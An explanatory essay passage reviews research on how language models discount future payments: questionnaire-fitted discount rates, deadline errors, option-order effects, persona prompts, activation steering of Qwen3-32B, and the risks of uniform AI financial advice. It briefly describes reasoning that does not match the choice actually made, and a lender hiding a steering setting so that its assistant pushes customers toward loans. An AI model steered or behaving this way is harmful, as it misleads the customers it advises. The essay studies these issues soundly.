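GPT-4's choices depended heavily on the language of the question. It took the later payment 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian. On average it was more patient in languages that allow the present tense for future events, as the hypothesis about grammar predicts for people. But when Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before choosing, the ranking of languages changed considerably and the overall share of later choices rose to 34.5%. The differences between languages are therefore poor evidence of how patient their speakers are, though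 two neighbours who asked for the same advice in different languages could still get different answers.

More recent models can look patient. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (June 2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues gave several models a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They fitted the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + kt) to the answers and compared them with published results for people.

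| Who answered | k per day | Delay that halves a reward's value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 days |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 77 days |
| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 40 days |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small models from the Chinese company Alibaba. On these figures, the models discount five to eight times less steeply than the control group. The paper gives a range of three to eight times, which also includes the Qwen models' answers when told to respond as heroin users. A k of 0.0016 means treating about $158 in a year as equal to $100 today, so these models are patient only compared with people who answer such questionnaires.

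A finer test of the Qwen models gave different results. In each question, the researchers raised the later sum until the answer changed, up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions, with a median k of 0.018, slightly less patient than the control group. When it had to reason first, it changed its answer on only 10. In one case it chose $31 today over $620 in a week. In another, where the researchers had told it to answer as a heroin user, it refused $924 in 160 days but accepted $925, although its written reasoning argued for the immediate money both times. A model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence of why it made a choice.

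Every choice in both tests included money today, so a single k mixes present bias with long-run patience. *Artificial Finance* (2025) separates the two by describing models' choices with the quasi-hyperbolic formula. Suppose a model treats $100 today as equal to $150 in a year, and $100 in a year as equal to $110 in two years. The second comparison gives a yearly discount factor, d, of 100/110, or 0.91. The first gives β × d = 100/150, so the present-bias factor, β, is 0.73. A system that advises on pensions could have a sensible d and still give bad advice because its β is low.

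### Choices that fit no discount rate

For some models there may be no rate to find. In January 2026, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered several open-weight models (models whose developers let anyone download them) choices between smaller and larger sums over delays of up to six months. They estimated the probability of waiting as

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r),

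where d is the delay, r is the extra payment as a share of the smaller sum, and σ turns any number into a probability. The model is indifferent when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at

r = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂.

For anyone who discounts, b₁ is negative and b₂ is positive, so the extra payment needed for indifference grows with the delay. For Qwen3-4B, that payment shrank as the delay grew. Most of the other models, from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families, also showed no regular pattern. Qwen3-8B showed the expected pattern, although its rates changed when it reasoned before answering. The formula is crude, but a better curve would not make Qwen3-4B's answers consistent with discounting.

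Reasoning first made models more consistent in other tests by Tak and colleagues, including choices between gambles, but it did not reliably help here.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested for a more basic failure. They gave each of 30 models 960 versions of an investment choice between $20,000 in six months and $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000 in ten years. Most versions stated a deadline. If it is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 can arrive in time, so even a perfectly patient adviser should choose it. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

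| Deadline | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 55% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 82% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 92% | 53% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At deadlines of one to five years, the second Qwen model almost always chose whichever option was presented first, which makes it look undecided. Only large commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave the right answer at least 95% of the time. Most open-weight models about the size of Qwen3-4B or smaller were right less than half the time. Most models were more accurate when the decision was described as a committee's and less accurate when it was described as a personal choice.

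The researchers attribute the Claude models' success to a rule of thumb, "under ten years, take the earlier payment", rather than to reasoning about the deadline. Their data do not show this, because the larger payment arrives after exactly ten years, so the rule and correct reasoning give the same answers. Moving the larger payment to year seven would distinguish the two.

With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 94% of the time when that option was presented second but only 17% when it was presented first, so its choices reflected the order of the options much more than a preference about time.

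These questions also cannot show whether a model is closer to Ines or to Karl. Anyone who discounts money at less than about 17% a year should prefer $100,000 in ten years to $20,000 in six months, so at rates of 1% and 5% both would wait every time. A choice between $20,000 in six months and $25,000 in ten years would separate them, because its break-even rate is about 2.3%.

### Adapting to the person served

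A model with an odd default time preference could still serve people well if it adapted to each of them. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, September 2025) tested how far 12 models adapt. Each model received lists of choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and gave the first question at which it would switch to the later payment. The researchers converted each answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95.

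The models were then told to be future-oriented or present-oriented. A model that followed both instructions perfectly would show a difference of 0.95 − 0.62, or 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close. Several models' answers barely changed, and GPT-4o's changed in the wrong direction.

The two successful models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. None of the 12 models changed its answers based on whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe. Mazyaki and colleagues see this as a failure of personalisation, but it may be better for a model not to infer patience from nationality, since the guess would often be wrong.

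The heroin prompts show how such guesses can fail. On the standard questionnaire, the instruction raised k by a factor of about 1.6 in both Qwen models, close to the twofold gap between the two human groups. But when Qwen3-8B had to reason first, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions and wrote about recovery and self-control. In one answer, it chose to wait 117 days for the same $54 it could have had at once. A model given a description of a type of person can produce a plausible story about that type, but this doesn't replace asking the actual person.

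An instruction from the user has more authority, but "be future-oriented" could mean a discount rate of 1% or 2%. A user who wants a particular trade-off has to state it or choose between worked examples.

### Impatience or poor planning

A model that neglects later consequences may be discounting them or failing to work them out. Suppose an action in a game loses 2 units this round and gains 3 in the next. With a discount factor of d per round, the action is worth −2 + 3d, so an agent with d = 0.5 refuses it. An agent that never looks beyond the current round also refuses, because it counts only the loss. If the later gain rises to 5 units, the agent that discounts accepts, because −2 + 2.5 is positive, but the agent that looks only at the current round still refuses.

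*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, October 2026) presents a method that fits a discount factor and, as a separate parameter, the probability that the agent looks only one round ahead on a given decision. The method also allows for random slips and a habit of repeating the last action. The researchers applied it to three open-weight models in games of one to five rounds. In one game, much like the reservoir, two players draw on a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much.

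Allowing for imperfect decisions improved predictions of choices that the researchers had held back. But they warn that the method may not separate preferences from planning in a unique way. Five rounds also give little evidence about time preference over decades.

Their main findings concern generosity and the environment, but they cast doubt on questionnaires in general. In one-off choices, all three models weighed another player's payoff about as heavily as their own. In the games, they gave it almost no weight, even in the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. If patience also differs between one-off choices and games, a model that answers money questions like Ines might still run a reservoir like Karl.

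### Changing a model's patience from inside

Engineers can also change a model's time preference without changing its instructions. Each layer of a language model represents every word or word fragment as a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. Adding a fixed list of numbers to these activations, a technique called steering, can shift the model's answers.

In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (August 2026), Mráz and Shenk used this technique on Qwen3-32B, a larger model in the same family. They took 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. A question about planning a project, for example, had one answer about the next 30 days and another about the next ten years. They recorded the model's activations for each answer and subtracted the average for short-term answers from the average for long-term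 ones. The result is a direction, a list of numbers that points from short-term towards long-term answers. While the model answered new questions, they added a multiple of this direction to the activations at one layer to push the model towards long-term answers, or subtracted it to push towards short-term ones.

In the test question, a user who had been offered some money now or more money later asked the model which to choose. Delays ran from an hour to ten years, and the later sum was up to 100 times the immediate one. The middle column shows how many times larger the later payment had to be for the model to be indifferent between the two, averaged over all delays.

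| Setting | Later payment needed | Share of answers that favoured waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Strong push towards the short term | 8.3 times | 36% |
| No push | 2.7 times | 55% |
| Strong push towards the long term | 1.1 times | 80% |

Over the same delays, a person with a constant rate of 1% a year would need 1.02 times as much on average, and a person with a rate of 5% would need 1.09 times. The unsteered model was therefore far less patient than Karl, and the strongest steering towards the long term brought it roughly to his level. Most of the effect came at long delays. At ten years, the model required more than 56 times as much under the short-term setting as under the long-term one. The true gap is larger, because under the short-term setting the model refused every ten-year offer, including 100 times the immediate sum.

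Adding a random direction of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects, so the result is not just from disturbing the model. But the original direction probably represents more than patience. Mráz and Shenk note that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and preventive, and short-term ones more practical and reactive. A moderate push towards the long term slightly improved the model's travel plans, while a very strong one made them worse. If a town steered its AI reservoir manager towards patience, the manager might also respond less well to a burst pipe.

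The June study, which shares an author with this one, found a smaller effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Steering multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and slightly stronger steering damaged the quality of the text. The researchers also traced where the model handles time by copying activations from a run with one deadline into a run with another and checking whether the choice changed. Inside the model, periods from seconds to centuries formed ordered clusters. Just before the answer began, a simple signal for "short" or "long" replaced this detail. That may help explain how a model can represent a two-year deadline and still recommend a payment that arrives in ten years.

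Steering lets an operator correct a model that is plainly too impatient, then check the correction by asking the money questions again. But a steering setting does not correspond to a single discount rate, because the same amount of steering has different effects at different delays and layers. A setting that imitates a 3% rate over one year may imitate another rate over thirty. Steering also does not distinguish pure time preference from caution about risk or an expectation of growing richer.

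It also doesn't determine which setting is right, and a decision that Ines and Karl share still needs a rule for combining their preferences. Users cannot see the setting. A lender could make its assistant favour the short term to sell more loans, and the advice would still sound reasonable to its customers.

For decisions with listed costs and benefits, a council can compare present values at the discount rates it chooses. Steering the model matters more for open-ended advice, where nobody has listed the costs and benefits and the model's defaults determine what it mentions.

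### One adviser for many people

*AI Financial Advice* (August 2026) compares language models' advice on saving and spending over a lifetime with an economic model in which people maximise their discounted wellbeing. If people followed the advice exactly, the economic model could explain their behaviour only with an unrealistically high discount factor, meaning extreme patience. GPT-4's answers in 2023 suggested the opposite, though the models and the questions both differ.

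The models' apparent patience may come partly from rules of thumb. Of the saving rates they recommended, 31% were multiples of 10%, and 34% of the recommended amounts were multiples of $5,000. An adviser who tells everyone to save 20% of their income implies a discount rate without having considered one. Some extra caution may also be useful, since clients often follow advice imperfectly.

Uniform advice can be costly even when it suits the average person. Suppose Ines and Karl each live on their savings forever and their wellbeing is the logarithm of what they spend. Whatever the return on savings, the best plan for each is to spend a share of the remaining savings every year equal to their own δ, so 1% for Ines and 5% for Karl. If someone with rate δ spends a share a instead, the plan is as bad as permanently losing a fraction L of the best plan's consumption, where

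ln(1 − L) = ln(a/δ) + 1 − a/δ.

If an adviser told both Karl and Ines to spend 3%, Karl would lose about 10% by his own standards and Ines about 59% by hers. She would lose more because spending at that rate uses up savings she wanted for a distant future that hardly matters to him. These losses would be smaller if lives were finite. Karl would lose more, about 55%, if he followed advice that suited Ines.

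Human advisers also misjudge the right discount rate, but their errors partly cancel because they don't all err in the same direction. If 1,000 advisers each misjudge the rate independently, typically by two percentage points, their errors average out to about 0.06 points. If everyone instead consults one model that is off by two points, the average error is two points. Millions of people would then all save too much, or all save too little, which could move interest rates and affect people who never asked for advice. A new version of the model could shift all of their plans within days, much as a change in official guidance shifts the estimated value of every regulation under review.

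Widespread advice from AI models also makes the evidence about what people want less reliable. Economists who use the descriptive method infer patience from how much people save and borrow, and a designer might train a system on the same data. If the savers and borrowers had followed a model's advice, the data would partly reflect the model's defaults, and the new system would treat those defaults as the public's own preferences. A town vote on a sea wall would have the same weakness if most residents had asked the same assistant how to vote.

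Published rules for AI models' behaviour give little guidance on time preference. Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, its Claude models should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. This discourages advice that feeds present bias, but the constitution sets no discount rate and does not explain how to combine the rates of people who share an outcome. A company could improve on this without choosing one rate for everyone by publishing the rates that each new version's advice implies, measured in several languages and with the options in both orders. Its assistants could also show a saver a more patient and a less patient plan for the same income and ask which they prefer.
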